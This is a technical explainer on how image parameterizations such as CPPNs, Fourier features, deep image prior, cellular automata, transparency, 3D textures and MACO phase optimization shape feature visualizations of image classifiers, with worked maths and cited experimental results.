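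In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (2020), Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues analysed the same matrix, which theorists call the neural tangent kernel. For a very wide network trained with very small steps, $K$ stays nearly constant. When the network learns to reproduce a given picture, the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with gain $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. In ordinary coordinate networks, the gains fall so fast with frequency that the network practically never learns the finest detail.

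Experiments show the same "spectral bias". Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. When they changed a trained network's weights in random directions, the high frequencies degraded most. Fine detail evidently requires a precise combination of many weights, which is found only in a small region of weight space.

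These results give a reason to expect CPPN pictures to be smooth, but they can't be used to predict how smooth a particular picture will be. They come from networks trained to reproduce a known target, and those networks were much wider than Lucid's 24 channels. Activation maximization has no target, and it normally uses Adam, which the kernel formula doesn't cover.

### Depth, activation functions and fine detail

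A CPPN can draw very fine patterns. Suppose each layer could apply the function $u \mapsto 2u^2 - 1$ to its input, which is close to what the squared half of Lucid's activation function allows. This function folds the interval from $-1$ to $1$ in half and stretches it back to full length. One fold turns a straight ramp from dark to light into a valley, and each further fold doubles the number of ups and downs. Four folds produce 8 complete waves across the picture, and eight folds produce 128, which is more than the 112 that a 224-pixel image can show.

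This explains why, as *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports, deeper CPPNs give finer detail. It also explains why the detail is fragile, since every later fold roughly doubles the effect of a small change in the first layer. A CPPN can produce high frequencies as regular stripes, but it excludes speckle in which each pixel varies independently, because that would take about as many parameters as there are pixels.

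The activation function also affects the image. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the output before the sigmoid consists of polygons, each with an even colour gradient, joined at creases. Rahaman and colleagues derived a formula which implies that the Fourier magnitudes of such a picture eventually fall as $1/f^3$ in most directions and as $1/f^2$ at right angles to the creases. The magnitudes of photographs fall only as $1/f$, partly because photographs contain abrupt edges, which a ReLU network can only approximate with steep ramps.

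People who use coordinate networks to store photographs regard this smoothness as a defect. Tancik and colleagues remedy it by replacing the position $v$ with a list of waves before the first layer,

$$\gamma(v) = \big[\cos(2\pi\, b_j\cdot v),\ \sin(2\pi\, b_j\cdot v)\big]_{j=1,\dots,m},$$

with random frequencies $b_j$. They trained networks on a quarter of the pixels of each photograph and tested them on the rest. The score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in which a gain of 6 decibels means half the typical error. It rose from 19.32 with plain coordinates to 25.57 with 256 random frequencies, and on images of text from 18.40 to 30.47. The spread of the frequencies mattered much more than the shape of their distribution. Too narrow a spread gave blurry results, and too wide a spread gave noise between the training pixels.

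*Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020) introduces SIREN, a network that puts the waves into every layer by using a sine as the activation function. In the paper's test on a photograph, SIREN and a ReLU network with wave inputs both matched the picture, but only SIREN matched its slopes. SIREN needs carefully chosen starting weights. The survey *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) describes a way to speed up training, in which the program writes each weight matrix as $\omega_0$ times a second matrix and adjusts the second matrix. This is a linear change of variables inside the drawing network, and under plain gradient descent it multiplies the steps in the weights by $\omega_0^2$.

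In feature visualization, either remedy would probably bring back speckle along with the detail. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describe the same trade-off, in which a preference for low frequencies can reduce sensitivity to fine disturbances when the target is smooth, while too wide a range of frequencies can cause overfitting. The spread of the $b_j$ would thus act much like the decay power in the Fourier basis.

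### What the restriction hides

A CPPN may be unable to draw fur, so a CPPN picture without fur doesn't show that the unit ignores it. Tesfaldet and colleagues tested this limitation by giving Lucid's CPPN photographs to copy. The objective was to match each photograph's activations in five layers of VGG, position by position, which the photograph itself would do perfectly. The CPPN's pictures were too smooth. A patch of a honeycomb was missing, and tiger fur looked smeared.

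Their own version, the F-CPPN, outputs a 10 × 10 grid of Fourier coefficients at every pixel instead of a colour. It draws a repeating texture in regions where a CPPN would leave a constant colour. The F-CPPN lowered the average error by about a third, from 160,000 to 107,000 (in squared differences between activations). Some of the improvement may come from its larger output layer, which has at least 14,700 parameters compared with the CPPN's 147.

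Tesfaldet and colleagues also tried the style objective from style transfer, which is looser because it ignores position. Both the CPPN and the F-CPPN did worse, and the CPPN often produced large areas of nearly constant colour. Yet the F-CPPN could draw these kinds of texture in detail when it had a picture to copy. They conclude that the optimization was getting stuck in local optima. Activation maximization is also a loose objective, so a vague CPPN picture can have at least three causes: the unit may not respond to detail, the CPPN may be unable to draw it, or the optimizer may have failed to find it.

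A CPPN also adds its own style to the picture. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* likens this style to light-paintings made by bending coloured beams with prisms and mirrors. Nothing suggests that the units of an image classifier detect light-paintings, so the sweeping curves must come largely from the CPPN. The saturated colours may too, since Lucid's CPPN produces red, green and blue directly, without the decorrelating matrix. One way to separate the unit's contribution is to visualize the unit with several CPPNs that have different depths and activation functions, and trust only what the pictures have in common. Another is to continue optimizing from the CPPN picture with Fourier coefficients, and see what the optimizer adds without the CPPN's restriction.

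### Smooth pictures that fool a classifier

A smooth picture doesn't necessarily look natural. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a program that evolved pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. For each class, it kept the picture that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had so far assigned to that class with the highest confidence. It repeatedly picked one of these pictures, altered it at random, and saved the result for every class in which it scored higher than the current picture. One version of the program altered pixels, and the other altered CPPNs built from sine, Gaussian, sigmoid and linear functions.

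After 20,000 generations, the pixel pictures had a median confidence of 21.59%. The CPPN pictures reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as real photographs, and many exceeded 99.99%. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped the CPPN pictures would be recognizable, but people would not guess the classes of most of them. Each confidence was an average over ten crops, some of them mirrored, so the CPPN pictures also scored highly when shifted.

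CPPNs can draw recognizable objects. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people choose which CPPN pictures survive, had bred some, and AlexNet often gave them suitable labels. The pictures evolved for AlexNet, however, contain just enough to set a class apart from the other 999. The starfish is orange on blue, the baseball has red stitching on white, and the remote control is a grid of buttons. Many of the pictures repeat one motif, and erasing some of the copies usually lowered AlexNet's confidence a little.

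A person who knows the label of such a picture can still often see what AlexNet is using, and Nguyen and colleagues propose the method as a form of feature visualization. But part of each picture is specific to one network. When the researchers evolved pictures for one of two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the other network gave the same label to about 64% of them. The figure was around 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

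They also retrained AlexNet with 9,000 of the evolved pictures in an extra class. Pictures evolved against the new network reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. The network had apparently learned to recognize CPPN pictures in general, since it also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures into the extra class. This matters for interpreting CPPN visualizations because the parameterization leaves marks that a classifier can detect, whatever the picture depicts.

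### An untrained convolutional network

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, also used a network's weights as the variables, but their network is larger than the picture. It is a convolutional network of the kind that people usually train on thousands of images, with about two million weights, or 13 for every colour value in a 224-pixel image. Theirs starts with random weights and never sees a training set. Its input $z$ is a block of random noise that stays fixed, and the program adjusts only the weights $\theta$ in

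$$x = f_\theta(z).$$

With so many weights, the network can produce almost any picture, including pure noise. Its results are clean because it fits the structure of an image before it fits noise. Ulyanov and colleagues trained it to reproduce a photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and white noise. The error fell quickly for the first two and slowly for the others. They describe the network as having high impedance to noise and low impedance to signal.

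A program can therefore clean a noisy picture by training a small network to copy it and stopping early. On nine standard colour images, this gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.22 decibels after 1,800 steps. Averaging the images from the last steps of two runs raised the ratio to 31.00, compared with 31.42 for CBM3D, one of the best denoising methods that need no training. In another example, compression artifacts had disappeared from an image after 2,400 steps but were back after 50,000.

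The architecture favours natural-looking pictures partly because it applies the same filters everywhere, so it can easily repeat a texture in different places. When networks were used to fill holes in pictures, deeper ones did better, and shortcuts between distant layers made the results worse.

Ulyanov and colleagues also used the method to see what information survives in each layer of AlexNet, by searching for an image with the same activations as a given photograph. With a total variation penalty, the images for two of the last layers were still noisy, while the untrained network often gave interpretable ones. A network trained to reverse AlexNet tended to produce blurred averages. In the journal version (2020), they also apply the parameterization to activation maximization and report that it works well.

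For interpreting a unit, the great advantage of an untrained network over a trained generator is that any face in the picture must have come from the classifier. Its weakness is that it is hard to know when to stop optimizing. In denoising, one can stop before the network reproduces the noisy image exactly. In activation maximization, nobody knows what the picture should look like, so stopping when it looks good lets the viewer's expectations influence the result.

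### Cellular automata

In a neural cellular automaton, each pixel is a cell with a short list of numbers, the first three of which are its colour. At every step, three fixed filters measure the slopes and curvature of the values across a cell and its eight neighbours, and a small network turns these measurements into a change in the cell's numbers. All cells share the same network weights, which are the variables of the parameterization.

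In *Self-Organising Textures*, Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) first trained cellular automaton rules to imitate sample textures. The program runs the automaton for 32 to 64 steps, feeds the colours to VGG, and compares the activations with those of the sample. It then sends the gradient back through all the steps to the rule's weights. To visualize a unit, they replaced this objective with the activation of a channel in Inception, the family of classifiers that includes GoogLeNet. They were inspired by butterflies with lifelike eyes on their wings, since these patterns also arise from local interactions between cells. Mordvintsev's *Hexells* is an interactive demonstration of over a hundred rules trained with one objective or the other.

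The automaton never settles, so it produces a moving pattern instead of a still image. Because training evaluates the automaton after a random number of steps, the pattern has to satisfy the objective at every moment. In *Self-Organising Textures*, a rule trained on a photograph of bubbles produces behaviour that the objective did not specify: the bubbles drift without colliding, one collapses when two come too close, and damaged bubbles grow back.

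Because a random subset of cells updates at each step, every run gives a different result. The cells all start in the same state and follow the same rule, and the grid wraps around, so a pattern is equally likely to appear in any position. The training objective therefore averages over all shifts of the pattern, which should discourage speckle as random shifts do in other methods.

The drawback is that information moves at most one pixel per step, or 64 pixels in 64 steps. This limit suits a channel, which responds to the same pattern everywhere, better than a class whose objects have one head and one tail. Automata can still draw whole figures, and *Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) describes some that grow one from a single starting cell.

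In *Show HN*, esychology recently announced automata in which each cell is a small coordinate network that can fill many pixels, so the patterns reach high definition in real time. The three demonstrations are a figure that grows from a seed, surface textures that regenerate, and three-dimensional textures such as clouds. None visualizes a unit, but the same rules could be trained to activate a classifier's channel. The pictures would combine the automaton's local layout with the coordinate network's tendency to produce smooth detail.

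## Shared, transparent and three-dimensional images

Coordinate networks and cellular automata change how a program draws an image, but they still produce a flat, opaque one. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* also describes how to optimize a row of images with a common layout, an image with transparent areas, and the surface texture of a 3D object.

### Frames with a common layout

To study how two units interact, one can optimize a row of images whose objective changes gradually. The first image maximizes only unit A, the next might maximize ¾ of A plus ¼ of B, and the last maximizes only B. But every run starts from random noise and ends with a different layout, even when the objective is identical. An eye in the top left of one image may appear in the bottom right of the next, and these changes in layout make the smaller differences caused by the objective hard to see.

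The remedy is to build every frame $i$ from two parts,

$$P^i = \sigma\big(P^i_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid. All frames use the same shared part, which usually has a low resolution, and each has its own unique part at full resolution. The unique part alone can draw any picture, so the sum rules nothing out.

The article explains the effect with a toy problem. Two variables $x$ and $y$ each minimize $L(z) = (z^2-1)^2$, which is zero at $z = 1$ and $z = -1$. There are four solutions, and with independent random starts, $x$ and $y$ end with the same sign half the time. Now write $x = u + s$ and $y = v + s$, and let gradient descent adjust $u$, $v$ and the shared number $s$. Both slopes act on $s$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

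$$x' = x - \eta\,\big(2L'(x) + L'(y)\big), \qquad y' = y - \eta\,\big(L'(x) + 2L'(y)\big).$$

At the starting point $x = 0.5$, $y = -0.1$, the slopes are $L'(x) = -1.5$ and $L'(y) = 0.396$. Without a shared term, $y$ moves down by $0.396\,\eta$ and eventually reaches $-1$. With one, $y$ moves up by $0.708\,\eta$ because the slope at $x$ is much steeper. It soon crosses zero, and its own slope then helps carry it to 1.

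As a preconditioner, the shared term gives the sum $x + y$ a gain of 3 and the difference $x - y$ a gain of 1. The four solutions do not move, and the unaligned ones remain reachable. For example, a run from $(0.5, -0.5)$ still ends at $(1, -1)$, because the two slopes cancel in $s$. But the aligned basins grow a great deal near zero. By a rough calculation, about 95% of runs with small steps end aligned if $s$ starts at zero and $u$ and $v$ start at random values with a standard deviation of 0.1. This is a clear example of altered basins of attraction, the second of the article's four effects.

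With Adam, a single shared term may not be enough. In Adam's memoryless version, starting from $(0.5, -0.1)$, each step lowers $v$ by $\eta$ and raises $s$ by $\eta$, so $y$ does not change and never crosses zero. With two shared numbers, $y$ would rise by $\eta$ per step and cross zero.

Lucid, which uses Adam, adds six shared parts in its example with six frames of 128 × 128 pixels. Each is a low-resolution tensor, meaning a small grid of numbers that the program stretches to full size by interpolation. Four grids, from 64 × 64 down to 8 × 8, are common to all frames. The other two, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, exist in one version for each end of the row, and the frames in between get a mixture. (A later method builds a single image from grids at many resolutions.)

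The coarse grids determine the layout but little else. When all six frames came from a single 8 × 8 grid, their summed score after 512 steps was 363, compared with 6,464 when they shared one full-resolution picture. The detail that activates these units must therefore come from the finer grids and the unique parts.

The article's evidence is a pair of animations, one with jumping landmarks and one without. The second doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because it also uses a penalty on differences between neighbouring frames. In Lucid's example, sharing without the penalty aligns the frames much better, though not perfectly. The article doesn't measure how far landmarks move with and without sharing, though this would be easy to do.

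Sharing can also make images too similar. When Lucid's developers tried it on pictures of one unit in front of different backgrounds, the pictures came out essentially identical. Because sharing suppresses differences in layout, an aligned row may understate how much the preferred images of two units differ in this respect.

### Transparent areas

The second construction gives each pixel a fourth number, its opacity or alpha, between 0 and 1. An image network accepts only red, green and blue, so the program first lays the picture over a background:

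$$O_{rgb} = I_{rgb}\,I_a + BG_{rgb}\,(1 - I_a).$$

Here $I_{rgb}$ is the picture's colour, $I_a$ its opacity, $BG_{rgb}$ the background and $O_{rgb}$ what the network sees. (The published pictures use a gamma-corrected version of this formula.)

With a fixed background, the opacity would mean very little. On black, for example, the network receives $I_{rgb}I_a$, so an opaque dark grey and a half-transparent lighter grey are the same input, and a transparent pixel is the same as a black one. If a unit detects a white ball on a black surface, the surface would come out transparent, although it is part of what the unit detects. As the article points out, optimizing an ordinary picture and erasing whatever matches the background could give the same result.

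The program therefore draws a new random background at every step, so the score stays high only if the background showing through the transparent areas has little effect on the unit. The developers tried real photographs and several kinds of noise, found no meaningful difference as long as the backgrounds were random enough, and settled on smooth Gaussian noise. They also tried backgrounds optimized to *lower* the score, hoping to narrow down the important area. These generally worked no better than noise and seemed to produce an opaque shield around the object.

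Random backgrounds create a new problem. A fully opaque picture hides them completely and gives the network its best input every time, so the ascent makes everything opaque. The article's solution is to multiply the objective by the average transparency:

$$\text{obj}_{\text{new}} = \text{obj}_{\text{old}}\cdot\big(1 - \text{mean}(I_a)\big).$$

Full opacity now scores zero. Differentiating with respect to the opacity $\alpha_p$ of one pixel, in a picture of $N$ pixels with mean opacity $\bar\alpha$, shows that making the pixel more opaque pays only if

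$$N\,\frac{\partial\,\text{obj}_{\text{old}}}{\partial \alpha_p} > \frac{\text{obj}_{\text{old}}}{1-\bar\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold that the gain from added opacity must exceed. It is 1.1 times the current score at a mean opacity of 10%, and 10 times the score at 90%. Optimization therefore starts by making the least useful pixels transparent when the picture is mostly opaque, but can focus on exciting the unit when the picture is mostly transparent. The rule assumes a positive score. If a unit's score starts below zero, making the picture more opaque increases the product.

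Transparency is most useful for visualizing a single neuron, which is a channel's detector at one position. An ordinary picture is opaque everywhere, so it doesn't show which areas strongly affect the neuron and which barely do. With an alpha channel, pixels that contribute too little fade away. Whole channels don't have this problem, because every part of the picture lies near the centre of some neuron's field of view, and the picture fills up with copies of the pattern. If a channel's score were simply proportional to the opaque area, the product of the score and the transparent fraction of the image would be largest at 50% opacity, whatever the channel detected.

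A transparent pixel may still contribute to the objective, but by less than the penalty for making it opaque, which depends on the rest of the picture. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists the method under its fourth effect, optimizing another kind of object, but the method also changes the objective. The article's evidence is again a set of pictures for several layers and units. An alternative that takes less computation, used in *VITAL* (2025), is to optimize an opaque picture and compute its transparency from the gradients accumulated during optimization.

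Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) tested the recipe on a different task in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*. They optimized three-dimensional objects to match captions such as "a sculpture of a rooster", using an objective from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. Each object is a cloud of coloured density, and transmittance, the share of light that passes through, plays the role of transparency. To evaluate the objects, they rendered each one from a new angle and measured how often a second CLIP model picked the right caption out of 153.

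Their results confirm that random backgrounds and a reward for transparency work only when combined. Adding the reward alone changed the retrieval rate from 25.8% to 23.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding random backgrounds as well raised it to 44.1%. With plain white or black backgrounds, the scenes were diffuse because the optimizer spread faint material across the background. With random backgrounds but no reward, it filled the scene with opaque material that hid the backgrounds, as the 2018 article suggests it would.

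In a comparison that used random backgrounds throughout, multiplying the objective by the transparency reward, as in the 2018 method, did not raise the rate, which was 35.3% without any reward and 34.6% with it. The rate rose to 62.1% when Jain and colleagues stopped rewarding transparency beyond a target of 88%. Adding the capped reward to the objective instead of multiplying also gave 62.1%, and they preferred this version because it was more stable. They attribute the difficulty with the product partly to its non-convexity.

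There may be a simpler reason, which would not apply to neurons. The product works if an empty picture scores near zero, but a CLIP score measures similarity and needn't be small for an empty scene. If an empty scene scored 0.2 and a good object covering half the view scored 0.3, the product would favour the empty scene by 0.20 to 0.15. A neuron that responds only to its own pattern would barely respond to an empty picture, so this problem would not arise. Still, a target seems sensible for neurons too, and Lucid's developers used one in their background experiments, where a penalty pulled the mean opacity towards 25%. With a target, however, the user decides how much of the picture remains visible, so only the location of the visible part is evidence about the unit.

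### Painting a solid object

A graphics program stores an object's shape as a mesh of triangles and its colours as a flat image, the texture. The UV mapping gives each corner of a triangle a position in the texture, and the renderer fills the triangle with the piece of texture between its three positions. Since a closed surface can't be flattened without cuts, the texture holds the object's surface colours in several patches, like the pieces of a sewing pattern.

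The simplest way to decorate an object with a unit's preferred pattern is to optimize the texture as an ordinary picture and wrap it around the mesh. Three things go wrong:

- Points on either side of a cut are neighbours on the object but far apart in the texture, so the patterns don't meet and a seam appears.
- The patches lie at different angles in the texture, so a pattern that is upright in the flat image is tilted on parts of the object.
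- The mapping stretches some triangles more than others, so the same pattern comes out large in one place and small in another.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* instead optimizes the texture through views of the object. The program starts with a random texture in Fourier variables. At each step it places a virtual camera at a random angle, aims it at the centre of the object and renders a picture. The network scores this picture, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the score for every pixel. The renderer maps each pixel to a point on the texture, so the program can pass the gradient back to those points and update the texture before rendering the next view.

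The mathematics is simple because the mesh doesn't change. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, describe the same approach and note that the rendered picture from a given viewpoint $v$ is a linear function of the texture $t$. The program in effect maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[a(M_v t + b_v)\big],$$

where the matrix $M_v$ picks out and blends points of the texture, $b_v$ is the background, and the renderer computes both anew for every view.

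Optimizing the texture through rendered views removes the seams, because a view of a cut shows both sides in one picture, and patterns that continue across the cut produce a stronger response in the network. The patterns are also upright and similar in size in the rendered views, whatever their angle and scale in the texture. The Fourier variables don't help with the seams, because they bias the optimization toward textures that are smooth on the flat sheet, where the two sides of a cut may be far apart.

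The article assigns this construction to the fourth effect as well. Averaging over viewpoints probably also suppresses speckle, much as random shifts do, but it doesn't by itself guarantee patterns that people can interpret. Athalye and colleagues used the approach to fool classifiers. For example, they 3D-printed a turtle that still looks like a turtle, but a classifier took it for a rifle from most angles. They deliberately kept the changes to the texture small, which feature visualization doesn't do.

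The article shows its textures on models that readers can rotate, and it compares the flat and rendered versions by eye. It also applies style transfer to textures. With van Gogh's *Starry Night* as the style, the program put stars in every view because it scored each view separately. The article fixes this by comparing the painting with a running average over recent views. In feature visualization, scoring each view separately pushes every side of the object to excite the unit. A texture full of eyes therefore shows that the unit responds to eyes, but not where on an animal they would need to be to excite it.

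In *StyleMesh*, Höllein, Johnson and Nießner (2021) tested the 2018 method on style transfer for scanned rooms, where the camera moves around inside the scene. A wall seen at a shallow angle gets patterns that look right from that angle but stretched from the front. A surface seen from both near and far gets a mixture of large and small patterns. Rendering therefore doesn't remove the problems of orientation and scale in general. It works well for a single object partly because the camera stays at a similar distance and always faces the centre.

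Höllein and colleagues measured consistency by projecting a later video frame back onto an earlier one and averaging the colour difference, across ten scenes. For frames 20 apart, the difference was 1.723 with the 2018 method, 2.165 with an earlier method by Kato and colleagues, and 1.566 with their own method, which accounts for depth and viewing angle. All three methods optimize through views, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain over a flat texture, which Höllein and colleagues dismiss for rooms because of the many seams.

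### Changing the shape as well

The 2018 article left the mesh fixed and suggested optimizing its shape as a next step. Dream Fields did something similar, optimizing density and colour together. When Jain and colleagues trained on a narrow range of camera angles, a bird looked realistic from the front but incoherent from the side. Training on views from all around the object gave the best shape, though using one caption for every angle could repeat a pattern on several sides.

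Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, adopted the term "differentiable image parameterization" and the formula $x = g(\theta)$, but replaced CLIP with a model that generates images from text. They found that even with renders from different views, the optimizer could take another shortcut by painting a squirrel on a flat surface instead of forming its shape. To discourage this, they rendered the object in plain white at random steps, so that only its shape affected the score.

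These projects produce objects for people to look at, but a renderer can also be used to study units. Nguyen and colleagues had already listed this among the open opportunities in their survey, because it lets a researcher vary one factor of a scene, such as the lighting, in a controlled way. *Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that predicts the responses of neurons in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain. The program deforms a sheet or a sphere until its rendered image excites a chosen model neuron. The camera and the light are fixed, the object has no texture, and four penalties keep the mesh smooth and its triangles regular. On simulated neurons with known preferences, the method recovered the right striped patterns.

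For the V4 neurons, the shapes resembled flat images that an earlier method had optimized for the same neurons, but excited the neurons less. Elumalai and colleagues attribute the weaker response to the missing texture, since V4 neurons are thought to respond to texture as well as shape. The penalties on the mesh may also have weakened the response. The resemblance is partly due to selection, because Elumalai and colleagues chose neurons whose flat images already looked like shapes.

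Once the shape was finished, the researchers rotated it and moved the light separately, which flat images don't allow. One neuron tolerated moderate rotations but responded strongly only when the light came from near the front, somewhat above and to the right. The frontal part of this preference is hard to interpret, because the program had optimized the shape under a light close to the camera, and a shape optimized under one light will tend to work best under that light. Optimizing the shape again under a light from the side and comparing the best scores from the two runs would show whether the neuron itself responds more strongly to frontal light.

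## Optimizing phase with the magnitude held fixed

Thomas Fel, Thibaut Boissin and colleagues introduced magnitude constrained optimization (MACO) in the 2023 paper *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, because the Fourier recipe was producing poor images on large recent networks. MACO keeps the Fourier basis but fixes the magnitude of every wave and optimizes only its phase, or position. This makes it more restrictive than the scaled Fourier basis, which can produce any image, but less restrictive than a coordinate network or a mesh.

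### Too much fine detail

Fel and colleagues first used the Fourier recipe to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, maximizing the class scores of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into square patches and relates them to one another. They then compared the average spectrum of these pictures with that of ImageNet's training photographs. The optimized pictures had much more energy in the high frequencies, though Fel and colleagues only plotted the two spectra and did not give a figure for the difference.

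They did not see the same excess in older networks such as VGG, and suggest that boosting the low frequencies may stop working when a network is too deep. But the networks differ in more than depth. For example, the first layer of a ViT processes each patch separately and can respond to any wave that fits inside one, whereas VGG's first filters are three pixels wide. Repeating the measurement on shallow and deep versions of the same architecture would show whether depth is the cause.

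The scaled Fourier basis cannot rule out an excess of high frequencies, whatever its cause, because it multiplies each variable by a fixed scale but doesn't limit the variable itself. For a 128-pixel image, Adam moves the longest wave 64 times as far per step as the finest wave along an axis. Suppose the longest wave reaches its preferred strength after 20 steps and stays there, while the gradient keeps pushing the finest wave in the same direction. After step 20, the finest wave is stronger relative to the longest than it would be in a photograph, and by step 1,280 the two are equally strong.

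A penalty could limit the magnitude of the highest-frequency Fourier component, but it would require choosing a weight. MACO fixes the magnitude of every component, so it stays the same however many optimization steps are run.

### Turning the waves

The Fourier recipe adjusts both parts of a coefficient $a + ib$. MACO writes the same coefficient as $r e^{i\varphi}$, with magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$, and adjusts only $\varphi$:

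$$x = \mathcal F^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\big[\,|\mathcal F(x)|\,\big].$$

The program computes $r$ once, as the average magnitude of each wave over a collection such as ImageNet, and can reuse it for every unit and every network. In the pseudocode, Fel and colleagues draw each starting phase at random between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Because the phases for $k$ and $-k$ are opposite in a real-valued image, a 512 × 512 image has about 131,000 free phases per colour channel, half the number of pixels.

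The gradient passes from the network to the image as usual, and from there to the phases. Let $G(k)$ be the Fourier transform of the image gradient $\partial a/\partial x$, and $\gamma(k)$ its phase. For an image of $N$ pixels, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \varphi(k)} = \frac{2\,r(k)}{N}\,|G(k)|\,\sin\big(\gamma(k) - \varphi(k)\big).$$

Each wave therefore shifts towards the phase of the gradient and stops when the two match, because the derivative with respect to phase is then zero. A stronger wave would raise the score further, but the magnitude is fixed.

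The formula also shows that MACO keeps the old preconditioner. A wave's phase changes at a rate proportional to its magnitude $r$, and shifting the phase moves the image by $r$ times the change in phase. Under plain gradient ascent the gain is therefore $r^2$, which falls roughly as $1/f^2$, as in the scaled Fourier basis. MACO also makes the gain exactly zero for any change in a wave's magnitude.

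Fel and colleagues used NAdam, a version of Adam with a different form of momentum, for 256 steps at a learning rate of 1.0. Each phase turns by roughly one radian (57 degrees) per step while its gradient keeps the same sign. That shifts the longest wave in a 512-pixel picture by about 80 pixels and a two-pixel wave by a third of a pixel. Because phase is periodic, steps this large cannot make the picture's contrast grow without limit, which would be a risk with ordinary coefficients.

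Before each step, the program also applies two random transformations. It adds noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every colour value, and it crops a random part of the picture, averaging 25% of its size, and resizes that part for the network. The Fourier recipe needed ten transformations in the same experiments.

The crops may reduce speckle more than their simplicity suggests. If the 25% refers to the width, a crop from a 512-pixel picture is 128 pixels wide, and the program must enlarge it to the usual network input of 224 pixels. A two-pixel wave then becomes 3.5 pixels long, so the finest waves a network could respond to are missing from its input, apart from the added noise. The effect would be much stronger with the default settings in *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, part of the documentation for Xplique, a library that Fel and colleagues maintain. Those settings use 32 crops per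 step and shrink them from 50% to 5% of the picture over the course of the optimization. A crop 5% as wide as the picture is about 26 pixels wide, and the program enlarges it almost ninefold.

### What all the pictures share

Fixing the magnitudes fixes two other properties of the picture. One is its total energy, the sum of its squared pixel values. The other is its autocorrelation, which measures how similar the picture is to a copy of itself shifted by a displacement $d$:

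$$\sum_p x(p)\,x(p+d) = \frac1N \sum_k r(k)^2\, e^{2\pi i\,k\cdot d}.$$

The phases don't appear on the right-hand side, so every picture with this magnitude has the same autocorrelation, whether it shows a shark or a computer keyboard. The total energy is also the same, because it is the autocorrelation at $d = 0$.

Holding the magnitude fixed is a poor fit for a unit that detects regular stripes. A picture of stripes that repeat every 8 pixels matches itself when shifted by 8, 16 or 24 pixels, while the average autocorrelation of photographs falls off smoothly. For a given energy, the ideal picture for such a unit puts all the energy into one wave. If the magnitudes follow the $1/f$ rule exactly in a 128-pixel picture, that wave holds about 0.03% of the variance. A less selective unit, which accepts a whole octave of frequencies and a 30-degree range of directions, could use about 2.5%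 of the variance.

Fixing the magnitude is less of a limitation for a neuron that sees only part of the image. The optimizer can shift the phases of all the waves in the neuron's frequency range so that they line up in one place, forming a strong patch of stripes, and cancel elsewhere. Regular textures that cover a large area are harder to produce.

Under a fixed norm, the image that most activates a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of the unit's weights. With fixed magnitudes, the best image takes its phases from the weights and its magnitudes from photographs. A unit that detects only fine detail would therefore get an image dominated by coarse waves that have no effect on it. The gradient for those waves is zero, so their phases keep their random starting values. The result would be a natural-looking, cloudy background with some meaningful detail on top, and a viewer could easily mistake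 the background for something the unit detects. Making several images from different random starts would help, since the irrelevant structure should differ between them.

Plain backgrounds are also hard to draw. Suppose the ideal image for a unit is an object that covers a tenth of the picture, on a uniform mid-grey background. All the variance would have to fit inside the object, so its contrast would be $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times the average for the picture. If colour values range from 0 to 1 and their typical deviation from mid-grey is 0.2, those inside the object would need a typical deviation of 0.63. The maximum is 0.5, so some of the variance has to go in the background.

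The constraint only fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images, although Fel and colleagues write that it keeps their visualizations in the space of natural images. The random starting picture already has these magnitudes, and it looks like clouds, while real photographs rarely have exactly these magnitudes. Averaging also loses some energy, because the square of an average magnitude is smaller than the average of the squares. If each wave's coefficient had a Gaussian distribution across photographs, every MACO picture would have 79% of the average energy of a photograph.

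Fel and colleagues optimize phase rather than magnitude because experiments on human vision found that people recognize objects mainly by phase. But one of the works they cite for this is by Guyader and colleagues, and according to its title, rapid scene categorization depends on amplitude, another word for magnitude. Fixing the magnitudes may therefore matter little for an animal class and more for a class that is a kind of scene.

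Fixing the magnitude in each channel doesn't determine how red, green and blue vary together, because that also depends on the phase differences between the channels. If the phases are independent, the channels are uncorrelated, so MACO needs a decorrelated colour space just as the Fourier basis does.

### Keeping colours in range

The published formula has no step to keep colour values within the network's input range, but an implementation needs one. Xplique's function has a setting for this range, with a default of −1 to 1. In Serre Lab's *Horama*, a smaller library that contains the PyTorch code for MACO, the default is −2.5 to 2.5.

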